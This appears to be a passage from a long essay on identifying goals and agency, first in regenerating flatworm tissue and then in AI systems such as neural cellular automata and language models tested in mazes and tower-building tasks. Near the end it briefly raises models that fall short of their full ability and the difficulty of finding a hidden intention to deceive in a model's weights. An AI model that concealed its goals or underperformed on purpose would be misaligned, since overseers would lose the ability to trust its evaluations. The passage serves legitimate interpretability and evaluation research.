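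Worms adapted to barium could differ in gene activity from untreated worms even if their cells' rule had not changed. The rule may always have been "if the voltage drops, make more pumps". In barium the voltage drops, so the cells make more pumps, just as a thermostat runs its heater for longer in cold weather. To find out whether the rule changed, researchers could give adapted and unadapted cells the same voltage and chemical signals and see whether they respond differently.

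A stricter test would make a helpful response harmful, like replacing the thermostat's heater with a cooler. Barium only stops some channels from working. Suppose cells normally protect themselves by making a particular pump. Researchers could alter the pump so that it pushed the voltage in the wrong direction, without changing how the cells control its production. Cells with a fixed rule would keep making the pump as their condition got worse, while cells that met the causal definition would make less of it and, if they could, find another way to correct the voltage.

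The sequencing results also don't show that a living head is the goal. The cells may only be regulating their own voltage, with the head's survival as a side effect. The first test for a terminal edge could separate these possibilities. Researchers would need to keep the head alive whatever its voltage, then check whether the cells still adjust their channels in barium. If the cells did, the algorithm would label the voltage itself as a utility. If they stopped, the voltage would be only a means, and the head's survival would be a better candidate for the goal. Sequencing worms after they have grown tolerant heads can't separate the two possibilities, because by then both the voltage and the head have recovered.

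### Explanations that do not require a new policy

The cells may have a general response to stress that happens to work against barium, and some of the evidence supports this. In the larger cluster of worms, some genes associated with responses to toxic metals such as copper and cadmium were more active. Kapsetaki and colleagues also found that immune genes were more active, which they suggest may be a reaction to bacteria that multiplied as the old heads decayed. A built-in response would explain why ten of the 12 worms changed in similar ways, but the similarity would also make sense if the problem had only one or two good solutions.

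Researchers could test this explanation with a drug that opens potassium channels, which shifts the voltage the other way. A general stress response should involve many of the same genes as before. If the cells changed their ion channels in the opposite direction, they would be responding to the voltage itself. This result would rule out a general stress response but not a fixed feedback rule, since a thermostat connected to both a heater and a cooler can correct errors in either direction.

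Selective survival of worms is another possibility. The 12 sequenced worms came from a group of 50 and had all regrown their heads, so worms that responded differently may have died. The survivors could therefore look more alike than the whole group would have. Selective survival is less likely to explain the tolerance itself, because the worms were clones and all 12 had lost their original heads, so they were not fully tolerant at the start. They could still have differed in their ability to grow a tolerant head. An experimenter could test whether the survivors were already unusual by cutting each worm in two, sequencing one half at once and putting the other in barium.

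Selection could also act on cells within each worm. A new head grows from stem cells, and a few of them may already have had a combination of channels that worked in barium. If the others died and these multiplied, the new head would consist of tolerant cells even though no cell had changed its rule. Researchers could test this by marking stem cells before exposure and counting how many have descendants in the new head.

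Even if this is the explanation, it would not settle whether the tissue had adapted. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) count a similar process in the immune system as learning. The body produces immune cells with partly random differences in their DNA, and selection among them allows it to recognise substances that neither it nor its ancestors have met. By the same reasoning, a tissue could change its policy as some cells survive and others die, even if each cell's policy is fixed.

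The barium experiments so far do not show that flatworm tissue meets the causal definition, because a fixed response to stress or to changes in voltage would explain the published patterns of gene activity just as well.

### Natural selection as a creation process

A tissue that fails the test by itself could still pass as part of a larger system, as the thermostat does. Kenton and colleagues mention designers and training runs as creation processes but not natural selection, though the idea extends easily to selection. Suppose the ancestors of today's flatworms had lived in water containing barium for thousands of generations. Worms whose channels worked in barium would have left more descendants, and today's worms would have inherited different rules for making channels. The lineage would have changed its policy because its cells' actions had different effects.

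But on this reading, the algorithm would label reproduction as the utility and a normal body as a means to it. Many fish that live in permanently dark caves have lost their ancestors' eyes, because natural selection does not maintain an organ that no longer helps animals reproduce. An eye therefore fails the first test for a terminal edge, as the mouse's position did, and a flatworm's head would also fail if it stopped contributing to reproduction.

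A modeller who left out reproduction could get a different answer. Kenton and colleagues explain that if a model omits the real utility, the algorithm may instead label the variables that directly affect that utility as utilities. A model that ended with the finished worm could therefore make the worm's body form look like the goal.

The lineage reading also fails to separate tissues that behave very differently. Natural selection shaped both the ascidian embryo, which does not replace lost muscle cells, and the sea urchin embryo, which usually makes up for lost cells. It also shaped how mammals scar. Each of these would pass when considered with its lineage, so passing does not show whether a particular tissue can cope with a new problem. Even a bottle cap passes if we include its designers, which is reasonable as a statement about the designers but does not make the cap an agent.

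Hamidi and Deacon have a more basic objection to stopping the explanation at evolution. Biologists can trace an animal's drives to physiological setpoints, such as a preferred temperature, and trace those setpoints to evolution. But evolution can only begin once there are things that copy themselves with variations, and their existence also needs an explanation. Crediting evolution with the goal therefore leaves the goal's ultimate origin unexplained. This is a serious problem for a complete theory of agency, but less so for the causal definition, which concerns how a system responds to change, not how it came to exist.

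Hamidi and Deacon's more relevant argument is that evolution not only optimises fitness but also generates new forms without any objective, and in that process organisms need only be good enough to survive and reproduce. Some traits spread by chance. The proof that the algorithm is correct assumes that agents always make the best choice and never change their policy without a reason. A lineage exposed to barium might evolve a poor solution, change for reasons unrelated to barium, or die out. The algorithm might still detect that the lineage responds to the effects of its actions, but the proof would no longer guarantee that its result is correct.

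### Which variables count as mechanisms?

All these verdicts depend on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition leaves this choice open. They point out that we can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them.

The algorithm can classify the same behaviour differently depending on how we model it. For example, suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and always goes towards it. If we treat the cheese's position as an ordinary observation, the mouse follows one fixed rule, "go towards the cheese", and the algorithm finds no agent. If we treat the position as a mechanism, the mouse's rule changes between "go left" and "go right" depending on where the cheese is, so the mouse counts as an agent.

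The barium experiment allows the same modelling choice. If we treat the voltage drop as something the cells sense, they may be following one fixed rule for responding to it. If we leave that signal out and treat the whole pattern of gene activity as their policy, the policy changes when barium changes the effects of their actions. The tissue fails in the first model and may pass in the second, even though the cells behave identically in both. This conflicts with the standard that a verdict should not depend on arbitrary modelling choices.

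MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem in their own measure, MEG, which needs no mechanism variables. However, MEG scores a system's behaviour only in the situations it meets. They suggest that applying MEG to the results of interventions might fix this. For a flatworm, that would mean scoring its cells' behaviour in both barium and water.

The causal definition also has a partial defence. Kenton and colleagues interpret a change to a mechanism as one that lasts over many trials, and an object-level change as one that affects a single trial. They also require that experimenters know how to measure and change each mechanism. For a mouse in a grid, where a trial is one attempt to get the cheese, this makes the choice between mechanism and object level much less arbitrary.

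It is less obvious what counts as a trial for a flatworm. If a trial lasts a few minutes, a cell's pattern of gene activity is nearly constant between trials, so we can reasonably treat it as a policy. The change over weeks in barium would then be evidence that the policy adapts, but the outcome tested would be the cell's voltage. To test whether the worm's goal is a normal head, we would have to count the regrowth of a whole head as one trial. We would then need to compare how the same worms regrow their heads many times in water and many times in barium, but the sequencing experiments examined each worm only once.

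## Which is the agent: the cell, the tissue, the worm or the lineage?

When a flatworm grows a new head in barium, the agent could be the cells regulating their voltage, the tissue rebuilding an organ or the animal staying alive. Most formal definitions don't help us choose, because they take the system's boundary as given. For example, we have to list the decisions and target variables before we can compute a MEG score. Kenton and colleagues point out that Flint's definition doesn't specify which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment.

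The choice of where to draw the agent's boundary rarely matters for a mouse in a maze, which has an obvious boundary that stays the same, but a tissue has several possible boundaries, and they can move.

### Boundaries that move

When a planarian reproduces by splitting, one candidate for an agent becomes two, although no cell has to change its rules. Splitting can also change which end is the front. In *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023) followed 181 cut worms that had failed to grow heads after three days in a drug that blocks the ERK signalling pathway. Four weeks or more after the cut, 22% of them changed shape without further treatment. Most of these grew a normal head, but 18% of them first split, and a head then grew at the rear-facing wound. If the headless worm had the goal of growing a head at its front, the piece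 that grew one at its rear did not inherit that goal.

Gap junctions blur the boundaries between cells. According to *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, when a molecule enters a cell through one, nothing in the molecule shows whether it reflects that cell's past or its neighbour's. For example, a burst of calcium after an injury does not indicate which cell was hurt, so connected cells cannot easily keep separate memories. Because the junctions can open and close, the set of cells that share information can also change.

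*The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) describes two cases in which many cells behave as a unit. When experimenters disturb the signals that distinguish left from right in an embryo, each side becomes left or right at random, but all the cells on that side take the same identity. Frog pigment cells can also start to behave like melanoma cells. Chance affects which tadpoles this happens in, but within one tadpole either all the pigment cells convert or none do. If ten cells each had an independent 50% chance of converting, they would all agree in only one of 512 trials on average. The cells are clearly not independent, though a single signal that reaches all of them would be enough to explain their agreement.

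Levin sees cancer as the reverse process. A cell that loses its gap-junction connections no longer receives the body's signals and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. In his view, the self it maintains has shrunk to a single cell, though it is no more selfish than before. Changing the voltage of one group of cells made pigment cells spread like a cancer in genetically normal tadpoles. Making cells' voltage more negative stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours. In a later review, Levin adds that planarians and salamanders resist cancer despite regenerating well, which is surprising if a large supply of dividing cells makes cancer more likely.

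These results are good evidence that voltage affects tumours, but weaker evidence for a shrinking self, because the pigment cells converted together. If each cell had withdrawn from the collective separately, we would expect only some to convert.

### One agent or many?

The algorithm in *Discovering Agents* groups decisions that share a utility into a single agent. Nobody has shown that flatworm cells pass the causal test, but suppose two neighbouring cells in a regrowing head do. The algorithm counts them as two agents if each adjusts its ion channels only to correct its own voltage, but as one agent if both adjust their channels to keep the head alive.

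Gap junctions can change the number of agents. If two cells are so closely connected that they always have the same voltage, Kenton and colleagues' modelling advice implies that we should not treat their voltages as separate variables, because they cannot vary independently. If both cells work towards the same voltage, they share a utility, and the algorithm merges them into one agent. Blocking the junctions would make them two agents again. But if one connected cell works towards –50 millivolts and the other towards –20, each needs its own utility variable, and they remain two agents with conflicting goals.

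Kenton and colleagues consider this kind of merging a mistake in at least one case. They describe a robot that helps a person and has to infer the person's preferences from what the person does. The two have the same utility, and the algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent. The proof that the algorithm is correct excludes such cases by assumption.

They suggest a possible repair based on memory. An agent that remembers its earlier choices can plan its last decision first and work backwards, so its decision rules do not depend on one another in a circle. When two rules each depend on the other, they may belong to different agents. This test would probably divide a regrowing head into cells again, because if two cells each need to make a pump only when the other does not, the best rule for each depends on the other's. But the test could also divide a forgetful person into several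 agents, so it is not obviously better than merging.

Which agents a model contains also depends on its level of detail. In a common design for learning programs, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model contains two agents, because the actor tries to get a high score from the critic and the critic tries to predict accurately. A coarser model that leaves out the critic's predictions contains one agent, which tries to get reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. They reject a third that treats only the critic as an agent, because it implies that the program is not trying to influence its reward. A biologist could make a similar mistake by modelling a head only as cells that regulate their voltage and concluding that nothing in the worm is directed towards having a head.

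Leaving out a variable can also change what counts as a decision or a goal. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings. If a model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and accuracy is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model omits the blueprint, or the utility if it omits accuracy.

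The same thing happens with a regrowing head. Suppose its cells adjust their ion channels solely because this keeps the head alive:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ion channels, voltage, head survival | Ion channels | Head survival |
| Ion channels, voltage | Ion channels | Voltage |
| Voltage, head survival | Voltage | Head survival |

All three models describe the same cells, but the voltage is a means in the first, a goal in the second and a choice in the third. These labels are compatible because each is relative to the variables in its model. But anyone who took the second model as complete would wrongly expect the cells to keep correcting their voltage even if the head no longer depended on it.

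Kenton and colleagues require that experimenters can change each mechanism, which for now favours the second model for flatworms. Biologists can alter how channels affect a cell's voltage, as they do with barium, but nobody has yet made a head's survival independent of its voltage. On current evidence, cells may therefore look like the agents partly because they are easier to experiment on.

### When a whole does better than its parts

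Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, avoids choosing one level by asking whether a whole has more agency than its parts, regardless of whether either is an agent in an absolute sense. The parts have goals, such as reaching a preferred state, and these can conflict. He calls the unresolved conflict frustration. A whole has more agency than its parts if its organisation lets their frustration rise for a while so that it ends up lower than it otherwise would.

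For example, imagine four cells, each of which can be one of two types. Cells 1 and 2 tend strongly to match each other, as do cells 3 and 4. Each cell also tends weakly to match the cells in the other pair. Each mismatch within a pair adds 3 to the total frustration, and each mismatch between cells in different pairs adds 1. If cells 1 and 2 are one type and cells 3 and 4 are the other, the total is 4. If cell 3 switched, it would no longer match cell 4, and the total would rise to 5. Switching any other single cell would have the same effect, so cells that switch only when this lowers the total are stuck. But if cells 3 and 4 both switched, the total would fall to zero.

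Watson proposes comparing the frustration that remains once the system has settled, before and after a change in its organisation. We could write this as:

gain = average of E(s₁) − average of E(s₂)

Here E is the total frustration under the original constraints, s₁ is the state the original system settles in, and s₂ is the state the reorganised system settles in. The averages are over many starting states, 16 in the example. Cells that switch one at a time, in random order, finish with an average frustration of 2. Cells whose organisation also lets a pair switch together always finish at zero, so the gain is 2.

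This measure correctly assigns no agency to the ball in the bowl, because a smooth bowl has only one low point, leaving the ball no obstacle to get around and no gain to make. On a bumpy slope, momentum can carry a ball over a small rise into a deeper hollow, and Watson accepts this as a very slight form of agency. He does not count random shaking, because the detour has to reflect information about the landscape.

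A system can acquire such information without a designer. Watson describes simulated networks that settle, receive a shock that scrambles their state, and settle again. Each time, connections between parts whose states tend to match grow slightly stronger. The network can usually reach better solutions from more starting points, so it settles on them more often, and the changing connections make it more likely to do so again. After enough shocks, it finds good solutions to the original problem more reliably, though nothing has rewarded the network as a whole.

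The measure is harder to apply to tissues because someone has to decide what the cells' goals are. Watson considers survival and reproduction as possible goals. He points out that single-celled organisms do not normally form colonies of tens of trillions that last for decades on dry land, as the cells of a large animal do. But when a flatworm fragment shrinks its organs to fit a smaller body, many old cells die. Regeneration therefore makes things worse for the cells if each one's goal is its own survival, though it may not if the goal is a particular voltage. Watson acknowledges that defining the parts' goals differently can change an organism's agency or make it disappear.

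An experiment could reduce this freedom by establishing the cells' goal first. Researchers would isolate flatworm cells and find a condition that they restore by themselves, perhaps their voltage. They would then put fragments in barium, with the gap junctions open in some and blocked in others, wait for the cells to settle, and add up how far they were from their preferred values. A lower total in the connected fragments, especially after a temporary rise, would be evidence that the tissue has more agency than its cells. Blocking the junctions also affects what grows, so researchers would have to compare the fragments before new organs form.

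### How far does a goal reach?

Levin compares systems by the size of their goals. A system's "cognitive light cone" is the region of space and time containing the events it can measure and tries to regulate. A tick's is small because it has little memory and senses and acts only on what is next to it. A dog remembers much more but cannot care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. Humans can plan decades ahead and try to influence events across the planet.

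On this view, a cell and the worm it belongs to can both be agents. A single cell's goals concern its own chemistry, while a group of cells may work towards a particular limb length, which is not a property of any single cell. The light cones of cells, organs, animals and swarms overlap, and their goals can conflict. Levin expects experiments to reveal these levels by finding the setpoints each one defends.

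He calls the scale semi-quantitative and says it needs much more work. Researchers could measure its extent in space for a group of flatworm cells by disturbing the body at increasing distances from the group and finding the farthest disturbance that the group acts to correct. They could measure its extent in time by blocking the correction for days or weeks and checking whether it resumes afterwards.

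In existing experiments, stem cells throughout a planarian start dividing within hours of a wound, and cryptic worms retain the effect of octanol for at least eight weeks. These figures give some idea of the scale, but they measure how far an influence spreads and how long it lasts, and a system can respond to an influence without trying to regulate anything. Heating one end of a metal bar warms the other end, and a window cracked by a stone can stay cracked for years. A light cone measures the scale of a goal, and we have to know what a system is trying to regulate before we can draw one, so the cone cannot show that the system has a goal.

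*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* describes the light cone as the limit on goals that an agent can represent and pursue. This version is stricter because it requires representation. Flatworm tissue has no known record of a finished body, so we could not say that the tissue's goals are as large as the worm.

### Evolving a flag

Pio-Lopez and colleagues used a simulation to test whether evolution could turn cells that only maintain their own energy into a tissue that maintains a pattern. The task was the French flag problem, a standard one in developmental biology, in which a sheet of identical cells must form a blue, a white and a red stripe.

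1. All cells start blue. A cell's colour depends on how much it contains of a signalling molecule called a morphogen. Large amounts make it blue, medium amounts white and small amounts red.
2. Each cell contains a copy of the same neural network. The network controls how far the cell's gap junctions open on each side, how much morphogen it sends to its neighbours, and whether it sends signals that raise or lower a quantity called stress.
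3. Cells start with 70 units of energy and lose 0.8 at each step. They die if they run out.
4. The program scores each tissue over 100 steps by the percentage of cells with the correct colour. Selection on this score continues for 250 generations of 350 tissues.

The researchers focused on one evolved tissue that used stress in a lifelike way. Its match to the flag averaged 94.4% over 20 runs. When they turned two columns of the red stripe white at step 110, the tissue restored them within ten steps, although a few blue cells appeared in the white stripe. When they turned the whole red stripe white, the tissue died. In runs of 1,000 steps, its match averaged 87.7%. Evolution had not selected for repair or for survival beyond 100 steps.

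With stress held at zero, the same tissue reached only 67.3%. But of ten successful tissues the researchers compared, only this one needed the stress signal, and three did better without it. When the researchers changed the target pattern halfway through development, this tissue scored 89.2% and the other nine averaged 73%. The researchers suggest that stress signals help tissues adapt to unexpected conditions. One tissue is too few to show this, because it may have differed from the others in many ways.

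The more important limitation is that the modellers supplied the target pattern as an explicit objective. At every step, each cell received energy according to how closely its stripe matched the flag. Its network also received the size of the connected group of same-coloured cells it belonged to, and the percentage by which this differed from the correct size of a stripe. The cells continued to receive this energy and information after step 100, which makes the repair and long-term stability less surprising. Evolution did find a way for cells to reach the pattern using signals between neighbours, without the modellers telling each cell which colour to become.

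The simulation also provides little evidence about how separate agents become one. Cells in the same stripe depended on a shared result from the first step, and every cell in a tissue had the same network, so selection could not favour a cell that exploited its neighbours. A better test would let cells find energy independently, allow their networks to differ, and remove the stripe-size error from their inputs. If a tissue still evolved to repair a large pattern, this would be much stronger evidence that goals can grow from those of cells to those of a body.

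Pio-Lopez and colleagues found that the simulated tissue sometimes started remodelling long after it had settled, and they liken this to the headless flatworms that changed weeks after being cut. The resemblance is only weak evidence for this particular model, because many systems can stay in a nearly stable state for a long time and then leave it.

### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues would expect these accounts to draw different boundaries, since they argue that agency is always relative to a reference frame. They cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which for some activities can count as part of the person holding it. Similarly, we could draw a learning program's boundary around its whole neural network, or around only the last few layers and treat the other layers as part of its environment. The program's best policy can depend on which boundary we choose.

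Whether cells in barium have adapted also depends on the frame, because we can count as adaptation either any change in output or only a change in the rule. Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to future work.

A verdict about agency probably does need a frame, but calling the choice of frame arbitrary goes too far, because some frames predict better than others. Treating each tadpole's pigment cells as one unit correctly predicts that they will all convert or all stay normal, while treating them as independent does not. For cryptic flatworms, a unit smaller than the whole worm works better, because neighbouring pieces of the same worm can grow different ends.

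The best frame also depends on the question. The lineage helps explain why a worm's cells follow the rules they do, because the goal-directedness of organisms evolved by natural selection, as James DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026). The signals in the nearby muscle are much more useful than the lineage for predicting which end will grow at a particular wound.

But a unit that helps us make good predictions is not necessarily an agent. We can best predict how a row of dominoes will fall by treating the row as a unit, but the row has no goals. For flatworm regeneration, the best-supported unit at present is a region of interacting cells around a wound, which is larger than a cell and smaller than the worm. To find out whether such a region is an agent, researchers would have to change what its signals do and see whether the region starts to use them differently.

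## What do these cases show about finding goals in AI systems?

Training a neural network, like natural selection, favours some outcomes over others but does not have to leave a record of them in what it produces. A trained network may therefore steer towards an outcome that nobody can find recorded inside it, as a regenerating flatworm seems to do.

Neural networks are much easier to study than worms. Researchers can copy a network thousands of times, return it to the same state before every test, and read every number in it. In some cases they also know exactly what outcome the training favoured, while nobody knows the equivalent for an embryo.

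### A lizard that regrows its tail

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states based on those of their neighbours. People usually write the update rule by hand. In 2020 Alexander Mordvintsev and two colleagues at Google, working with Michael Levin, replaced the rule with a small neural network. They trained the network so that a single cell would grow into a chosen image, such as a green lizard. The result is called a neural cellular automaton.

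Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, repeated the procedure, which works as follows.

1. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four give its colour and opacity, and the other 12 are hidden numbers with no assigned meaning.
2. At each step, a cell senses its own numbers and how they vary across the cells next to it. A network with about 8,000 weights, identical in every cell, turns this into a change in the cell's numbers. Some cells, picked at random, skip the step.
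3. After 64 to 96 steps, the training program compares the picture with the target image and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.
4. Each round starts from pictures in a pool of 1,024 that earlier rounds produced. The program erases circular patches from some of them and replaces the worst with a single cell, so the rule has to learn both growth and repair.

The trained rule grows the lizard in about 50 steps. If someone then erases part of it, the remaining cells fill in the gap.

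Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025) reports that some of Mordvintsev's patterns regrew without being trained on damage, while others needed that training. Training a pattern to withstand damage to its eyes could also make it grow a spare third eye. An observer who assumed that the system was working towards a two-eyed animal would have been wrong, as would one who assumed the same of the flatworms that kept extra eyes after surgery.

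Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, measured how much difference the training makes. Their recovery score is 100% if a damaged picture returns to its earlier quality and 0% if it does not improve. A negative score means the picture kept getting worse after the damage. One design scored 59% when trained with a pool of earlier pictures and −196% without one. During training, they damaged only pictures from the pool, so the comparison can't separate the effect of practising repair from that of starting with partly grown pictures. The design of the cells also matters, since a version whose cells sensed a wider area scored 98%.

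Both versions of the first design were trained to match the target image, but only one repaired damage. Knowing what training rewarded is therefore not enough to predict what a system will do in situations that training did not cover.

### What the definitions say about the lizard

The lizard is an optimising system by Flint's behavioural definition, because it reaches the same picture from a single cell, a half-grown pattern or a damaged one. The version trained without a pool is not, at least for this kind of damage. Both classifications describe behaviour accurately, but recovery is poor evidence of a goal. Spitznagel and Keuper also tested ordinary image networks, which produce a whole picture in one step with no cells and no regrowth, and these scored 100%.

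Retargetability, the ease with which a small change gives a system a different target, was a better test when applied to flatworms. Cellular automata score surprisingly high on it. Spitznagel and Keuper trained a single rule to grow any of five images, depending on a label that every cell receives. When they switched the label after one image had grown, the cells turned it into another. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, found adjustments to the weights that make a pattern wider or taller by a chosen amount, including sizes they had not used in training. Each adjustment has 320 parameters, about 2.6% as many as the network. The cells of Flint's tree each have their own copy of the genes, but all the cells in an automaton share one set of weights. A programmer can therefore change them all with one edit, a convenience of computers that has little to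 do with goals.

A definition that requires an internal representation of the goal leads to the opposite conclusion. Training used the target image as an explicit objective, but the finished program does not contain that image or compare its output with it. The weights hold information about the lizard, since different weights would grow a butterfly. But this information specifies how each cell responds to its neighbours, and no cell holds a picture of the whole animal.

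The system could still contain smaller targets. Masumori and colleagues found that each of the hidden numbers has its own spatial pattern across the lizard. Perhaps these patterns encode each cell's rough position, and the rule then pushes the cell's colour towards the right one for that place. This would resemble the position signals in flatworm muscle.

Other automata do store their targets. According to Hartl and colleagues, the design in *EngramNCA* (2025) keeps information about the target in private states within each cell. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which researchers gave an automaton a memory, so that it could either store a pattern pixel by pixel or learn a rule that produced it. It stored the pattern when it only had to reproduce it, but relied more on the rule when the researchers added noise to the training. So two systems can produce the same picture even if only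 one of them stores a copy, and the training conditions can determine which kind we get.

The intentional stance does reasonably well, since "it wants to be a lizard" predicts that a damaged lizard will recover. But the simple design rule "it repairs the kinds of damage it was trained on" predicts this too, and also predicts that an automaton without such training may fail. MEG scores a goal by how much better than chance it predicts behaviour. Many different cell updates lead to the same lizard, so the goal of growing a lizard doesn't predict which update a particular cell will make. An invented goal of making exactly the updates the cells make should therefore score higher than the objective that the programmers really used.

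By the causal definition, the finished lizard is not an agent because, like other policies with frozen weights, its rule would not change if its actions had different effects. If a programmer reversed the effect of every update, so that an update that would have made a cell greener made it less green, the cells would go on responding to their neighbours by the same rule, and the picture would presumably fall apart. If the programmer made the same change before training, training would find a different rule.

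An experiment by Masumori and colleagues comes close to this test. They erased a patch of the lizard and then blocked all very small updates beyond a certain distance from the wound. The other updates did not make up for the loss. Repair was significantly worse unless the area with normal updates included about 74% of the living cells.

The behavioural definition correctly captures that the lizard's form returns after familiar damage, and the causal definition that the lizard cannot find a new way to reach that form. Both kinds of fact matter to someone responsible for an AI system, and neither can be inferred from the other.

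### Can anyone read a goal from the weights?

If a network contains no readable objective, its weights may not show what it was trained to do either. Rajcic and Søgaard could not tell from the weights of up to 1,000 small classifiers which of two tasks each had learned, although a straight boundary could solve either task. They tried both linear and non-linear probes (classifiers trained to read information from a network) and acknowledge that the probes could be why they failed.

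This result does not generalise very far. Shuffling the units in a network's hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network does. A layer of 96 units, the size that Hartl and colleagues used, can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁰ ways. A probe that treats the position of each weight as meaningful is very unlikely to learn from 1,000 examples that the order doesn't matter. Rajcic and Søgaard would have a stronger case if they had shown that the same probes could detect some other property that can definitely be determined from the weights.

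Hartl and colleagues expected the same difficulty, noting that two automata trained separately will most likely have incompatible weights even if they behave identically. They avoided it by giving all their automata a common starting point. They first trained one shared network together with adjustments for 120 emojis, then froze the shared network and trained about 25,000 further adjustments, one for each target image.

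The direction in which these adjustments varied most was correlated with the width of the target image (r = −0.71), and the next was correlated with its height (r = −0.73). Moving an automaton's weights along these directions made its picture narrower or taller, so the directions affect growth as well as carrying information about the target. Moving the weights along another direction made a single picture split into two copies.

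This is encouraging for AI systems, because developers often train several versions of a model from the same base. But the method has serious limits. The directions for width and height also changed the picture's brightness. A second method of finding them gave almost unrelated directions that also worked, so the weights did not record width in a single place. Reproducing an individual automaton accurately took thousands of directions. Above all, the researchers already knew all 25,000 targets and could check what each direction meant. Someone looking for an unknown goal in one language model has no such list, and an intention to deceive is far more complex than the width of a picture.

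### Language models that could try harder

Most studies of goals in language models look at what the models do, and a model may fail at a task for lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this confusion by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved had it fully used its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result)

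A score of 1 means the model used all of its relevant ability, even if it did the task badly. A score of 0 means it did no better than choosing at random.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it estimated every block's height that accurately.

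Suppose a model builds towers from two of four blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 centimetres tall on average, and the best two make one 17 centimetres tall. If the model can measure blocks well enough to average 16.8 centimetres but its towers average 16.2, its score is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67.

In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since replaced by newer models. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, and they typically failed by taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

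The models ranked similarly across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. However, the score depends on the assumption that models perform as well as they can on the small tasks. If they perform below their ability there too, the score will be too high.

The approach also treats impossible goals more sensibly than MEG, which gives them a score of zero. When nothing the system does can help, using its full ability gives the same result as choosing at random, so this formula's score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. To use the formula on tissue, though, biologists would need to measure its cells' abilities separately, and the work of tissue rarely divides into subtasks as neatly as building a tower of blocks does.

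### A language model in a maze

A model can also fail because it represents its surroundings incorrectly. Arghal and colleagues looked for such errors inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open spaces to mazes. The researchers compared each move with the best available one.

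About 97% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model also reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. But when a grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of trials.

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes the text. On 11×11 grids, a non-linear probe correctly identified the contents of about 76% of squares, while a linear probe managed only 39%. On average, the non-linear probe placed the goal within two squares of its true position, even on the largest grids.

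On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many of the errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That may be true, but the figure needs to be compared with the result for an unrelated map. Two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid, so even an unrelated map would make many wrong moves look right. Overall, the real grid accounted for the model's moves slightly better than the single most likely reconstruction did.

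There is also some evidence that the model plans. A probe used activations recorded just after the model had finished reasoning to predict its next move, and was right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best probe predicted the next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Reading information from a model does not show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the model's move only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The probes may have found a copy of information that the model was using elsewhere.

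### Lessons for testing AI systems

Experiments on tissues showed that it is useful to change the effects of a system's actions as well as its starting conditions. Neither study of language models changes the effects of actions much. Rotating a grid changes only the starting conditions. Removing the door comes closer because it makes the key useless. The model's continued pursuit of the key is one of the most informative results. Everitt and colleagues replaced a fifth of the moves in some tasks with random ones, which makes actions less reliable but does not require a different strategy.

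A stronger test would make "left" move the model to the right without telling it. A language model receives the result of each move as input, so it could detect the change and switch moves, although its weights stay the same. As with cells in barium, whether this would count as a change of policy depends on whether we treat the earlier moves as part of the model's sensory input. The switch would matter for safety either way, because the model would have found another way to reach its goal, which the automaton could not do.

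Researchers also need to test where they draw the boundary of the system. Repair in the lizard depended on most of its body, so an observer who watched only the cells around the wound would have missed much of the process. For a language model, the boundary could include only the weights, the model and the reasoning it writes, or the model, its written reasoning and the software that carries out its actions. Arghal and colleagues found that the choice matters. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75% to 60%, while its next move became easier to predict. Someone who examined only the later activations could conclude that the model had largely lost track of its goal, when it may already have used the information in the map to choose a move.

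Every method should also be tried on systems known to lack the goal, as the image networks that scored 100% for recovery show. Arghal and colleagues included some useful controls, such as a matching grid without a key. But the text given to the model marked the goal square, so a probe might find that square's location in any model given the same text. The researchers could give the model the same grid and ask it to count the walls. If the probe located the goal square just as well, it would be detecting information from the text rather than the model's goal.

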